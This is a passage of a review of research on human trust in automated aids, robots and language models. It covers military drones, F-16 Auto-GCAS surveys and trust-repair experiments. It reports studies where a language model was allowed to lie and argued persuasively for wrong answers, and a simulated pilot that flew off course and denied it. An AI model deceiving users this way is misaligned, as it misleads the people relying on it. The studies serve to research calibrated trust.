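In most of these experiments, one person judges pictures. A 2019 experiment came closer to military work. McNeese, Demir and colleagues, in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, put 44 university participants into 22 teams to fly a simulated remotely piloted aircraft based on the US Air Force's Predator. One participant planned the route and the other photographed targets. The third team member, the pilot, was presented as a synthetic agent but was actually a trained experimenter who typed in a restricted vocabulary.

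Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, four in one session and six in another a week or two later. The experimenters introduced failures in which displays broke down or the pilot misunderstood messages. In the last ten minutes of the last mission, they simulated a cyber-attack in which the pilot flew towards enemy territory and denied doing so. Only 41 per cent of teams dealt with the attack successfully.

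Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth, on a five-point scale. McNeese and colleagues suggest that team members thought worse of the pilot after having time between sessions to reflect on it. The cyber-attack is a simpler explanation, because participants filled in the second questionnaire soon after a teammate had apparently lied to them about where it was going. A drop of half a point seems mild after that. Participants rated their trust after only two of the ten missions, so nobody can tell whether it declined gradually from the fifth mission or was intact until the last ten minutes.

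Inconsistencies in the paper's reporting add to the doubt. The text describes the decline as significant, but the results table gives p = .051 for the overall change between sessions. The paper also gives two opposite descriptions of the answer scale. The results follow the one in which 5 means strong agreement, and under the other, trust would have risen.

McNeese and colleagues sorted 20 of the teams into low, medium and high performers, based on their mission scores and how many failures they overcame. Trust fell in all three groups, and the size of the drop did not differ detectably between them (p = .53). With 20 teams split three ways, only a very large difference would have been detectable.

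The groups differed on some of the 25 questions. Members of low-performing teams were less willing to tell the pilot about their own mistakes than members of medium-performing teams (3.31 and 4.35). High performers scored 3.79, so trust in the pilot did not rise steadily with performance. The groups differed more clearly in how people viewed their human teammate. People in low-performing teams were much more likely to wish they could keep an eye on that teammate (4.00, compared with 2.50 in high-performing teams). The high performers also came to enjoy working with the pilot less, and felt less as if they were talking to a person.

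McNeese and colleagues acknowledge that team performance could influence trust, rather than trust improving performance. Members of a team that keeps missing targets have good reason to doubt their teammates, whether human or machine. Trust ratings after every mission would have shown whether trust or performance changed first.

### Why learning needs feedback

The picture-sorting experiments suggest that people struggle to judge an aid when nobody tells them the right answer. Language models make the problem worse because they can argue fluently for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an adviser, usually a language model. The researchers told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to lie.

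In the third experiment, the most useful one here, students held five short conversations with the model. In the first four, the model argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth, it always argued for a wrong answer, against a correct one in which students had been 95 per cent confident on average. The table shows how many students accepted the wrong answer.

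| The model's record on the first four questions | No feedback | Feedback after each question |
|---|---|---|
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |
| Always right | 38% | 67% |

When students got no feedback, four consecutive wrong answers did not measurably put them off the model. It persuaded 48 per cent of them, compared with 38 per cent for the model that had been right, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .35). An earlier experiment, which used questions that students were unsure about, produced the same pattern. The model that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent.

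With feedback, students quickly and correctly learned that the model was reliable, but 67 per cent of them then gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. Feedback improves trust on average, but it can make the model's first error after a run of correct answers more dangerous.

The experiments also suggest that reliance on language models starts high and falls after bad news. In the fourth experiment, participants adopted the model's view in 83 per cent of first conversations that began in disagreement, compared with 50 per cent for a human adviser. In one later comparison, however, a good record raised the model's influence from 74 to 90 per cent.

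The second experiment gave students no feedback. They rated the model that had always been right as mistaken less often than the one that had always been wrong (3.0 versus 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. Researchers using only a questionnaire might therefore have concluded that the students were learning something, even though their choices suggested otherwise.

Feedback is necessary in these experiments, but Holland and Neyedli's results suggest that it is not always enough. Their participants saw the right answer 300 times, and their trust still didn't follow the aid's accuracy. The changes they had to notice were much smaller than the difference in Jones and colleagues' study, which compared a model that was never wrong with one that was never right. When an aid's accuracy drops from 80 to 70 per cent, the number of errors in a block of 50 rises from 10 to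 15, which is easy to miss without keeping count.

### Trust that rises without a result

People can also come to trust a model more without learning how good its work is. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *Authorship Drift*, asked 302 people to write a short argumentative essay with help from a language model and to rate their trust before each request. Trust rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, or about half a point over the average session of 4.67 turns. Participants' confidence that they could write the essay alone fell by 0.115 points per turn.

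Nobody had graded the essays when participants gave these ratings. Writers can judge a paragraph by reading it, so the rise has some basis, but they can also like a paragraph that contains an invented fact. The study doesn't compare trust with the quality of the model's help, so it can't show whether the writers were becoming better calibrated or just more comfortable.

The average also doesn't show how few people changed much. Park and colleagues classed 76.5 per cent of participants as stable and 15.6 per cent as increasing. To count as increasing, a participant's final rating had to be at least two points above their first. The increasing group started at 4.00 on average and the stable group at 5.96. Park and colleagues conclude that trust grew mainly among people who started low, but their definition partly guarantees this, because someone who starts at 6 on a seven-point scale can't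 rise by two points. All participants had used a language model within the previous month, and most began the study with trust near the top of the scale.

### Staff work with late or missing outcomes

A drone operator usually finds out within minutes whether the machine was right. A staff officer who uses a language model to summarise reports or draft courses of action may wait months to find out, or never know. The plan may never be used, and if it is used and fails, the cause may be the weather, the enemy or the fuel supply. Jones and colleagues make the same point about ordinary advice, where results can arrive late, depend on many other things or never arrive.

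Staff work therefore resembles the conditions without feedback more than those with it. On this evidence, staff who begin with high trust in a model will tend to keep it, whether or not the model deserves it, and a series of pleasant sessions may raise it. Officers differ from undergraduates answering physics puzzles, and their expertise should help them catch some errors. Jones and colleagues found that a wrong argument was less likely to persuade people who were both confident and correct. But officers are most likely to ask for help with matters they know less well.

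The feedback users do get may also be one-sided. If an aid advises against a route and the convoy takes another, nobody learns whether the first route was safe. Users therefore don't find out about these false alarms, but they remember any ambush the aid failed to predict.

A headquarters can create some feedback by giving the aid old problems with known answers, or by having someone check a random sample of its work against the original documents. Ten checks are too few, because an aid that is right 70 per cent of the time has about a one in seven chance of getting at least nine right, which would make it look at least 90 per cent accurate. With 50 checks, the chance of it scoring 90 per cent or better is less than one in a thousand.

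Researchers who follow staff over time should record both when each person used the aid and when they learned how its advice turned out. An officer who works on convoy timings may get 50 clear results in a month, while a colleague who works on an opponent's intentions gets none. If both report the same rise in trust, only the convoy officer has had much chance to find out whether that trust is justified.

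## How trust breaks after an error and how far it recovers

When operators learn that a machine was wrong, they usually trust it less. Some of the lost trust comes back on its own. Designers have tried to restore more of it by making machines apologise, explain themselves, deny fault or promise to do better, but the evidence that this works is weaker than one would expect from the number of experiments.

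### Three ratings and a group that gets no repair

The standard experiment measures trust before the error, after it, and again after an attempt to repair trust. The difference between the first two ratings is the loss, and the difference between the last two is the recovery. If trust goes from 5.0 to 3.0 and then to 4.0, people have regained half the trust they lost.

Trust may recover after an error for reasons unrelated to the repair. People calm down, and each minute without another error is some evidence that the machine mostly works. The comparison group therefore has to see the same error and get no repair. If trust recovers from 3.0 to 4.0 with the repair and from 3.0 to 3.6 without it, the repair added only 0.4 points.

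In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two construction tasks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44 per cent of their lost trust in a delivery task and 38 per cent in an information-gathering task. Every participant got the apology, so the study does not show how much trust they would have regained without it. In the firefighting game in *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), players whose robot gave no reason for letting them down regained 51 per cent. The tasks and scales differ too much for a fair comparison, but the 44 per cent recovery is not proof that the apology worked. Most of the recovery in Naderi and colleagues' study was also in ratings of interaction and communication,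 while ratings of competence recovered only in part, so participants may have responded more to the robot's manner than to its work.

Some experiments don't measure trust between the error and the repair. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) asked 400 people about their trust before each error and then only after the repair. This avoids a questionnaire between the mistake and the apology, but it can't distinguish a small loss of trust from a large loss followed by a strong recovery. The effect of the repair can only be judged by comparison with the group that received no repair. Another group had a robot that made no errors, which helped check whether trust was falling for some other reason, such as boredom.

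### The Dutch house-search experiment

*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) reports the same experiment on 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel. Participants watched first-person online videos of searches of two abandoned buildings. In each building, a different small drone flew ahead and advised them whether to proceed carefully or normally.

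On the first floor, the drone's warning was correct. On the second, it reported no danger, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. The thief fled, and the bomb turned out to be defective. Half the participants then heard an apology that blamed a faulty camera or sensor signal and added "I am sorry this put you in danger", while the other half heard no apology. On the third floor, the drone gave its last advice. Participants rated their trust once per floor, using eight statements and a six-point scale.

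| | Before the error | After the error | Last rating | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |

These averages combine people who heard an apology with people who didn't. Among the civilians, trust rose by 0.80 points with an apology and by 0.34 without one, a significant difference (p = .027). Both groups had lost about 1.7 points, so the apology group regained roughly 46 per cent of its loss and the other group roughly 20 per cent.

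Comparing only the final ratings would have overstated the apology's effect. The civilians who heard it finished 0.74 points higher than the others, but the published averages imply that they were already about 0.3 points higher before the error. The earlier gap may be due to chance, or to the design, since everyone searched two buildings and the apology group had already heard one apology when they started the second.

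The apology had no significant effect in the military sample (p = .174), and Kox and colleagues conclude that the civilian result does not apply to soldiers. Their explanation, which is plausible, draws on a debriefing in which some of the soldiers said that admitting a misjudgement is normal in the military but saying "I am sorry" is not.

The experiment doesn't establish that civilians and soldiers responded differently to the apology. One significant result and one non-significant result can come from effects of nearly the same size, and Kox and colleagues analysed the two samples separately without testing one against the other. Their published statistics allow a rough test. Expressed as a correlation between hearing the apology and regaining trust, the effect is about 0.28 for civilians and 0.18 for soldiers, but the written results don't give the direction of the soldiers' effect. If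 the apology helped both groups, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance more than half the time even if the true effects were equal (p of about .56). If the apology slowed the soldiers' recovery, the two groups did differ (p of about .01).

The military sample was also too small to be conclusive on its own. If apologies helped soldiers as much as civilians, an experiment of this size would still miss the effect about four times in ten. The samples differed in sex and age as well as occupation. The soldiers were all men, aged up to 49, while nearly half the civilians were women and none was over 30.

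The larger weakness is that the study used about five minutes of video in place of a working relationship. Participants could not ignore the drone or send it back to check a room, and they faced no consequences if it was wrong. Kox and colleagues had planned to use virtual reality, but pandemic restrictions forced them online. Participants also gave their last rating before learning that the drone's final advice was right. This was deliberate, to separate the effect of the apology from that of good performance. A real search party would know fairly soon whether the third floor was clear, and that might affect trust much more than anything the drone said.

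### Warning people beforehand

Each participant in the Dutch experiment saw one drone that stated how certain it was and one that did not. The stated certainties for the three pieces of advice were 80, 70 and 75 per cent. Anyone who took them literally would have expected 0.75 errors (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.25), so the one error that occurred should not have been very surprising.

Civilians trusted the two drones equally at first. After the error, they trusted the drone that had stated its certainty more than the other by 0.43 points, and the gap was still 0.35 points at the end. Soldiers also gave that drone higher ratings on average (3.54 against 3.35), but the difference in how far their trust fell was not significant (p = .092). Alhaji, Prilla and Rausch (2021), in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, found something similar when 32 people dismantled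 batteries with a virtual robot. Spoken feedback from the robot preserved trust when people could expect a failure, but made no difference when the robot was working reliably.

Warnings have a practical advantage over apologies because they arrive while the operator can still act. A search party that hears "70 per cent" can look round the corner first. This depends on the percentages being accurate, and a crew whose machine always gave 70 per cent would soon learn to ignore the number.

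### Apologies and explanations

Experiments on whether a robot's apology repairs trust have had mixed results. Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which it did and three in which it did not. They later pooled 22 studies, each with a group that received no repair, for a total of 3,763 participants. Hindi (2025), reporting on that analysis in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, says that apologies and explanations worked best but that the overall effect was small. Esterwood judged it too small to be of practical use.

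An average over 22 studies can combine repairs that work well with others that do nothing. Explanations are the most promising repair, because they can tell people something they didn't know. Webb and colleagues devised a game in which 38 people searched a burning building with a robot for about 20 minutes and rated their trust nine times on a ten-point scale. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire. Half the players got the message "I'm busy," and the other half got the explanation that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both versions.

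| Message | Just before refusal | Just after | End of game | Questionnaire before game | Questionnaire after game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy." | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 | 70.59 | 64.24 |
| Reason given | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 | 72.20 | 66.41 |

The explanation barely reduced the initial drop in trust. But by the end, players who had heard it had regained 98 per cent of the trust they had lost, and the gap between the groups was significant (p = .026). Researchers who took their last rating straight after the explanation would probably have concluded that explanations don't work.

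The questionnaire results are much less encouraging. Scores fell by 6.35 points without the explanation and 5.79 with it, which is practically the same. Webb and colleagues treat this as support for the explanation because the first fall was significant (p = .047) and the second was not (p = .090), but that is the same faulty inference as in the Dutch experiment. Players first filled in the questionnaire before they had tried the robot, which may account for some of the mismatch with the ratings during the game. The comparison group is also a problem, because its robot said "I'm busy", which is rather rude in an emergency, and a silent robot might have lost less trust.

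How far trust recovers also seems to depend on why the partner failed. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), by Kox and three colleagues, a human or robot partner explained after a dangerous encounter either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route for the sake of the mission. Explaining the failure as a detection error repaired every aspect of trustworthiness, while explaining it as a deliberate choice repaired only the partner's perceived ability and left people doubting its goodwill and integrity. The results were the same for human and robot partners.

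Players in the firefighting game forgave a robot for deliberately leaving them, at least in their ratings during play, but the robot had left to rescue someone. A soldier may find it harder to forgive a machine that put the timetable ahead of the patrol's safety, however clearly it explains its choice. In that case the explanation gives the soldier useful information about the machine, and trust should probably stay low.

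### Denials, promises and repeated errors

Denials are usually a poor response to an error. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found that they caused more discomfort than apologies or compensation, whether the robot had failed through incompetence or a lack of integrity. Earlier experiments summarised in *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) suggest that a denial can be worse than saying nothing. A denial could still be correct when the machine was right, for instance if someone had entered the wrong coordinates, but it should then be possible to confirm this from the logs.

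Promises carry a different risk. According to the same summary, trust falls further after a robot breaks a promise than after it fails following a simpler kind of repair. If software says "I'll do better next time" but nobody has changed it, the operator will probably see it break that promise eventually. Compensating for the error may work better. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared compensation with apology, denial, explanation and silence and, as its title indicates, favored compensation. A search drone, for example, might compensate by rechecking the rooms it had already declared clear.

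Trust is harder to repair after several errors. *Robot* (2023), from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an experiment with 240 people in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three mistakes. *WSM-Aware HRI* likewise reports that verbal repairs become less effective as errors accumulate.

Esterwood and Robert found a partial exception. Their participants checked ten boxes that a robot had picked, and the robot chose the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. It then apologised, denied the mistake, promised to improve or said nothing. Apologies worked better for people who thought the robot capable of feelings, and this advantage over silence was significant (p = .025). They claim the same for denials, but people who credited the robot with feelings tended to lose less trust anyway, and the comparison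 with silence was not significant (p = .147). Allowing each strategy's effect to change from one mistake to the next did not improve their statistical model (p = .29), so there was no clear sign that apologies became less effective with repetition, though the test covered only three mistakes in under half an hour.

Full recovery may also not have been a good outcome. A robot that picks the wrong box three times in ten is about 70 per cent reliable, and people who had expected more of it should end up trusting it less. No strategy fully repaired trust, but this may partly reflect people learning how reliable the robot was rather than a failure of the strategies.

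### Goodwill from earlier work together

Most trust repair experiments test whether people regain trust in an unfamiliar machine after it fails, but a crew that has used the same machine for a year already has a history with it. De Visser, Momen and colleagues, in *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams*, describe a model based on relationship equity, the running balance of helpful and costly acts between two partners who work together repeatedly. This balance includes social and emotional exchanges as well as task results. Under this model, a machine that has warned its crew of danger many times has built up goodwill, which can help preserve the crew's trust when the machine makes a mistake.

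The Beta model makes a similar prediction by arithmetic, since one failure changes a long record of successes very little. The goodwill account is broader and harder to test. Goodwill has no agreed unit, and de Visser and colleagues write that attempts to quantify it are still under way. It is also distinct from trust only if crews that give a machine the same rating react differently to the same fault because of their history with it.

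Goodwill can also lead a crew to misjudge a machine. They may excuse the first few signs that it is getting worse, and after a large software update they may trust the new version because the old one performed well.

Crews that operate several machines may not judge each one separately. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a report for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones. For some students, one drone identified targets correctly only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three were always correct. Students who received no information about accuracy trusted all four about equally, so the inaccurate drone lowered trust in the accurate ones. Telling students each drone's accuracy and giving feedback after every response helped them rate the drones separately, but did much less to improve their accuracy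 in identifying targets.

Crews are sometimes right to lose trust in several machines after one makes an error. If four drones run the same software and one misreads a camouflaged vehicle, the other three will probably misread it too. But if the cause is a cracked lens, only the drone with that lens deserves less trust. Crews therefore need to know whether a fault affects one machine or the whole type, and a longitudinal study should ask them about each machine separately.

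### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt argue that teams should aim for a level of trust that is good enough for the job instead of trying to restore the earlier level. They call this satisficing. A team can do it by raising trust that is too low, dampening trust that is too high, or giving people more control so that the task requires less trust.

The third option is the most useful addition because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind. Suppose a drone misses a threat during a building search. The crew may still trust it to map empty corridors by itself, but have one member fly it by hand through rooms that may contain civilians. They trust the drone equally in both places, but an error near civilians could do more harm. Webb and Hunt want teams to agree before a mission which combinations of low trust and high moral stakes will trigger a switch to closer human control. That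 seems sensible, although taking over requires attention that a crew under fire may not have.

Their approach fits the evidence on verbal repair, which mostly shows partial recovery. It may not suit everyone, though. In an earlier experiment with 22 people, the researchers interrupted communication with two robots during a simulated search, and one participant said afterwards, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." More importantly, enough trust to get the job done isn't the same as the right amount. A crew may trust a drone enough to send it into a stairwell where it can't see. The definition of "enough" has to account for the machine's real performance, or any level of overtrust that keeps the mission moving will count as acceptable.

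### Trust that the machine has not earned

The main objection to trust repair as a whole is that an apology can restore people's trust in a robot without improving its sensors. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot can't do better and repairs trust effectively, people will trust it when they shouldn't and could be physically harmed. They also suggest that designers could make apologies more effective by encouraging people to see robots as capable of feeling, but acknowledge that many scholars would call this deception. Encouraging that belief would surely be a bad idea in a military system.

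In the Dutch experiment, the apology told participants that a camera had produced a faulty signal or a faulty detection, but not that anyone had fixed it. A careful listener should have become more doubtful about the next floor, yet civilians who heard the apology regained more trust than those who heard nothing. Kox and colleagues accept that maximum trust is not the goal and recommend repair for people who trust a machine too little. But the usual experiment can't show whether its participants trust too little, because any rise in trust after the repair counts as a success.

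A better experiment would independently vary whether the machine apologises and whether engineers have fixed the fault. Good repair should raise trust when the fault is fixed and leave it unchanged when it isn't. If an apology raises trust by half a point either way, it worsens calibration in the half of cases where the fault remains.

By this standard, the best way to repair trust is to fix the fault and show evidence that the fix worked. For example, a crew has a reason to trust a drone again if they are told, "The camera has been replaced, and it found 49 of 50 test objects this morning." Unlike an apology, this message doesn't depend on whether the crew thinks a drone can be sorry.

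### Recovery after the first day

The experiments by Kox and colleagues, Webb and colleagues, and Esterwood and Robert each ended within a single sitting, so they can't show whether an apology still helps the next morning. Projecting their curves forward doesn't help much, because the data fit very different outcomes. Players in the firefighting game who got no explanation regained half their lost trust in roughly ten minutes. If the remaining loss kept halving every ten minutes, 98 per cent of the lost trust would be back within an hour. If recovery instead levelled off where the game ended, their trust would still be nearly two points down a month later.

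Over days and weeks, influences absent from a 20-minute game can also affect trust. Engineers may find the cause of the error. Crews discuss it and settle on an explanation, as pilots in one of the military field studies did for a system's early faults. The machine may perform well on the next mission or fail again in the same way. Trust could also rise or fall with time alone. Drivers in the automated-driving study lost a little trust between drives even though nothing had gone wrong.

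The ten-mission experiment with the synthetic pilot lasted long enough to capture some of this, but its second questionnaire came right after a simulated cyber-attack, so it measured the immediate loss of trust and not any recovery. To track recovery, researchers would need at least one rating soon after the fault, another the next morning before anyone uses the machine, and more after the next mission and after any repair. The morning rating matters most because it alone shows how time and conversation have affected trust before people use the machine again.

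## Military field studies lasting weeks to years

Very few military studies have followed trust beyond the first days of use. The US Air Force surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots over several years as they got used to a system that can take the controls from them. The US Army collected trust ratings from soldiers who spent a month with armed robotic vehicles, and a Canadian company worked with military researchers to reconstruct its crews' trust from three years of flight tests. None of these studies published how any one person's trust changed over the whole period, so they show less about individual changes in trust than their length suggests.

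### A safety system that takes the controls

*Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (Richardson, 2017) reports that flying into the ground destroys more F-16s and kills more of their pilots than anything else. Typically, the aircraft is working properly, but the pilot is disoriented or has passed out under high acceleration. Earlier systems sounded a warning, but an unconscious pilot can't respond to it, and other pilots may start to ignore it after too many false alarms.

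The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes how the system uses a map of the terrain and recovers the aircraft at the last second. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control to the pilot. According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the crashes in the historical record.

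Pilots fiercely resisted the automatic pull-up system, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators (ASASI) that includes Air Force material from 2017. Their main worry was that the aircraft would pull up unnecessarily, perhaps during an attack. To find out how late the system had to wait, engineers asked pilots to fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. A recovery that starts later than that won't annoy them, but it must still start early enough for the aircraft's hardest pull-up to clear the ground.

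The nuisance budget is the time between when pilots would pull up on their own and the last moment when a recovery can still avoid the ground. For example, if pilots pull up 2.5 seconds before they would hit the ground, and the hardest possible recovery has to start at least 1.5 seconds before, the budget is one second. The system has to act within that second to be both tolerable and useful.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms increased their trust the most. The pilots also liked the chevrons, two arrowheads on the head-up display that move toward each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery, because the chevrons showed them when the system was about to act.

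Pilots who trust Auto-GCAS too little can switch it off and lose its protection. Too much trust is also dangerous, because a pilot who believes the system will always intervene may fly more aggressively than before. The designers assumed that pilots would not change how they flew.

### Three years of surveys and interviews

The Air Force introduced Auto-GCAS to its F-16 fleet in September 2014, and by February 2015 the system had been credited with its first save, an F-16 over Syria. *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems* (Lachance, 2015) announced a four-year field study with visits to bases in the United States, Italy and South Korea, and a large survey that went out in April 2015. Lyons, one of the researchers, later summarised three years of results in a briefing.

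| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | About 10% | About 20% | About 34% |

Lyons does not define the activation rate, but the figures are almost certainly shares of pilots, since about 12 per cent of the 142 pilots in the first survey said they had experienced an activation. They can't be shares of flights, because a system that acts only in the last moments before a crash would hardly activate on one sortie in ten.

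The figures also seem to be cumulative. If one in ten of the pilots who had never had an activation got one each year, the share who had ever had one would be 10, 19 and then 27 per cent. The third year had only 77 answers, so its 34 per cent is not clearly different from 27. The rising figures therefore don't show that the system was activating more often.

In the first year, pilots knew little about Auto-GCAS and many were confused by it. Some units flew with it off, and some pilots turned it off for formation flights. The system also made many errors early on. The effect of these errors depended on what pilots thought had caused them and how much technical information the pilots had.

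Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) analysed the first-year interviews in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* and found that pilots attributed faults to hardware. This probably protected the system's reputation, since mechanics can replace a bad part. More surprisingly, activations did not seem to harm it either, despite the test pilots' fears.

By the second year, stories of saved aircraft had spread throughout the pilot community. One save of a student pilot was captured on video, and Lyons calls it the tipping point. In the third year the video was "kind of legendary". The incident was probably the one in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*, in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight and the system rolled the F-16 upright.

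Pilots also got more practice through a related feature, the pilot-activated recovery system, which flies a recovery when the pilot asks for one. Instructors told them to use it in training, which let them feel what the aircraft would do without coming close to crashing. By the third year, Auto-GCAS was part of the pilot curriculum, and pilots were also using the pilot-activated system in operations.

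A new kind of nuisance appeared in the second year and caused growing concern. Trust rose in the third year even though a fix was still on the way. Lyons reports that by then pilots understood the problem, could predict it and had some control over it.

### Trust without personal experience

Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an Auto-GCAS takeover. The Beta model counts only the machine successes and failures that a person experiences firsthand, so it would predict no change in these pilots' trust. Their trust presumably rose because of other pilots' accounts, videos and training. Most laboratory studies exclude these influences, since participants work alone with a machine that nobody else has used.

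Pilots also did not necessarily learn much from an activation. The Air Force counted four confirmed saves by 2017, far fewer than the number of pilots who had experienced an activation. In many of the other cases, the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway, or the system may have acted too early. A video of the system saving an unconscious student is much more persuasive than a pull-up that may have been unnecessary, but it doesn't show how reliably the system will save a pilot.

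When a machine acts this rarely, a longitudinal study should ask people what they have heard about it as well as what they have experienced. If researchers had recorded when each pilot first saw the video, they could have compared pilots who had seen it with pilots in the same squadron who hadn't. They could also have checked whether trust kept rising among pilots who had already seen it.

### What predicted trust from year to year

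In the first year, three things each helped explain why some pilots trusted Auto-GCAS more than others: the benefits they saw in it, how well they thought it performed, and their "perfect automation schema", a general belief that automation should work almost perfectly. For the second year, Lyons names performance as the key driver of trust and does not mention the schema.

This fits Lee and See's view that disposition matters less as people gain experience, but only weakly supports it. Lyons gives no coefficients for either year, and the second survey was smaller. A true correlation of 0.2 would reach significance about two times in three with 142 pilots, but only about half the time with 100. The schema could therefore have mattered just as much in the second year without the correlation reaching significance.

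Predictors are even harder to compare when everyone rates one of them the same. By the third year, all the pilots saw large benefits in the system, which the briefing describes as a huge boost to trust. But if every pilot gives benefits the top rating, those ratings can't explain why some pilots trust the system more than others, even if the benefits are why they all trust it. An analyst who looked only at correlations might conclude that benefits had stopped mattering.

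Richardson analysed what appear to be the same 142 first-year answers differently, using a model in which people's use of a technology depends on how useful and easy to use they find it. The results supported the model, though a single survey can't show whether people's use of the technology or their favourable opinion of it came first.

### Whether the rise was real

The researchers do not appear to have linked pilots' answers across years. Lyons puts the sample at about 500 F-16 pilots, but the surveys and interviews add up to 721 responses, so some pilots took part more than once. They may have filled in a survey and given an interview in the same year. If every survey respondent had also been interviewed that year, the study would have needed only 402 different pilots, even if none returned in a later year. The totals are therefore compatible with three entirely separate groups of pilots.

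The number of survey answers fell by 46 per cent between the first year and the third, and sceptics may have been the first to stop answering. That could explain some of the rise in trust, but it could explain all of it only if the effect were extreme. If one in ten F-16 pilots still distrusted the system, a random sample of 77 would include none of them only about once in 3,000 tries. Unless "universal" was a loose description, either distrust had become rare or almost no distrustful pilots were answering. The interviews also suggest that trust rose, although there were fewer of them over time too.

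New pilots may account for more of the change in trust than missing sceptics do. Once Auto-GCAS was in the curriculum, pilots arrived at their first squadron having never flown an F-16 without it. As they replaced older pilots, average trust across the force could have risen even if no veteran came to trust the system more.

The system also improved. The researchers passed their findings to the engineers, and the test squadron at Edwards AFB in California, which worked on Auto-GCAS, also tests fixes for problems found in the field, according to the base. If fewer faults led to higher trust, the rise was real and at least partly deserved, but it isn't evidence that people come to trust an unchanged machine as they get used to it.

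Lyons's briefing describes trust only in words, without average scores or any measure of how widely they varied, so how big the rise looks depends on the words chosen. The briefing calls first-year trust "moderate at best", while Ho and colleagues say of the first-year interviews that pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Both descriptions can be true, since moderate trust in a new system with early faults may have been appropriate. But a reader who saw only the second would expect much less room for improvement. The Air Force Research Laboratory could settle the matter by publishing each year's average and spread, along with the wording of the questions.

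The study also did not measure trust before the first save. The first survey went out about seven months after fielding and two months after the reports from Syria. The study itself may have raised trust. The Air Force material in ASASI's slides lists extensive interviews and surveys of pilots among the factors that fostered trust. This is plausible, since pilots who see engineers act on their complaints have good reason to think better of the system. Trust might not have developed the same way in a squadron that received Auto-GCAS without researchers.

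Trust among F-16 pilots probably rose. Missing sceptics and generous wording seem unlikely to explain, on their own, the shift from wide disagreement to near unanimity, and the events that pilots cited are the sort that ought to change minds. It is unknown how much trust rose, or how much of the change took place within individual pilots.

It is also unclear whether the pilots' final level of trust was right. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground with more confidence, and Ho and colleagues found in the first year that the display could change how pilots flew on operations. By the third year, pilots had incorporated the chevrons into training and operations for strafing (diving at a target and firing at it). They may have been using the chevrons as a sensible extra cue for when to pull out of the dive, or they may have started to dive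 lower because they expected the aircraft to save them. Scores on a trust questionnaire would be high in either case, but records of the height at which each pilot pulled out, before and after the chevrons were introduced, would distinguish the two.

### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The Army's robotic vehicles were at a much earlier stage than Auto-GCAS. In *US Army soldiers wrap up first robotic combat vehicle experiment*, Roque describes how soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, spent about a month in the summer of 2020 trying out two crewed control vehicles and four robotic ones, all built from older armoured vehicles. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied 12 of the soldiers. Four crewed the control vehicles, and eight operated the robotic vehicles or fired their weapons by remote control.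 They trained in simulation and then on the real vehicles, then did live-fire gunnery and tactical exercises.

The gunnery results cover seven engagements for each of four crews. Crews reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of the 28 engagements. Four of the five failures came from the least experienced crew, which was slow to find and hit its targets.

Even so, trust was low. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with four descriptions of the robotic vehicles.

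| Description | Vehicle operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.14 | 3.50 |
| Safe | 1.86 | 3.67 |
| Trustworthy | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| Autonomous capability | 1.43 | 2.00 |

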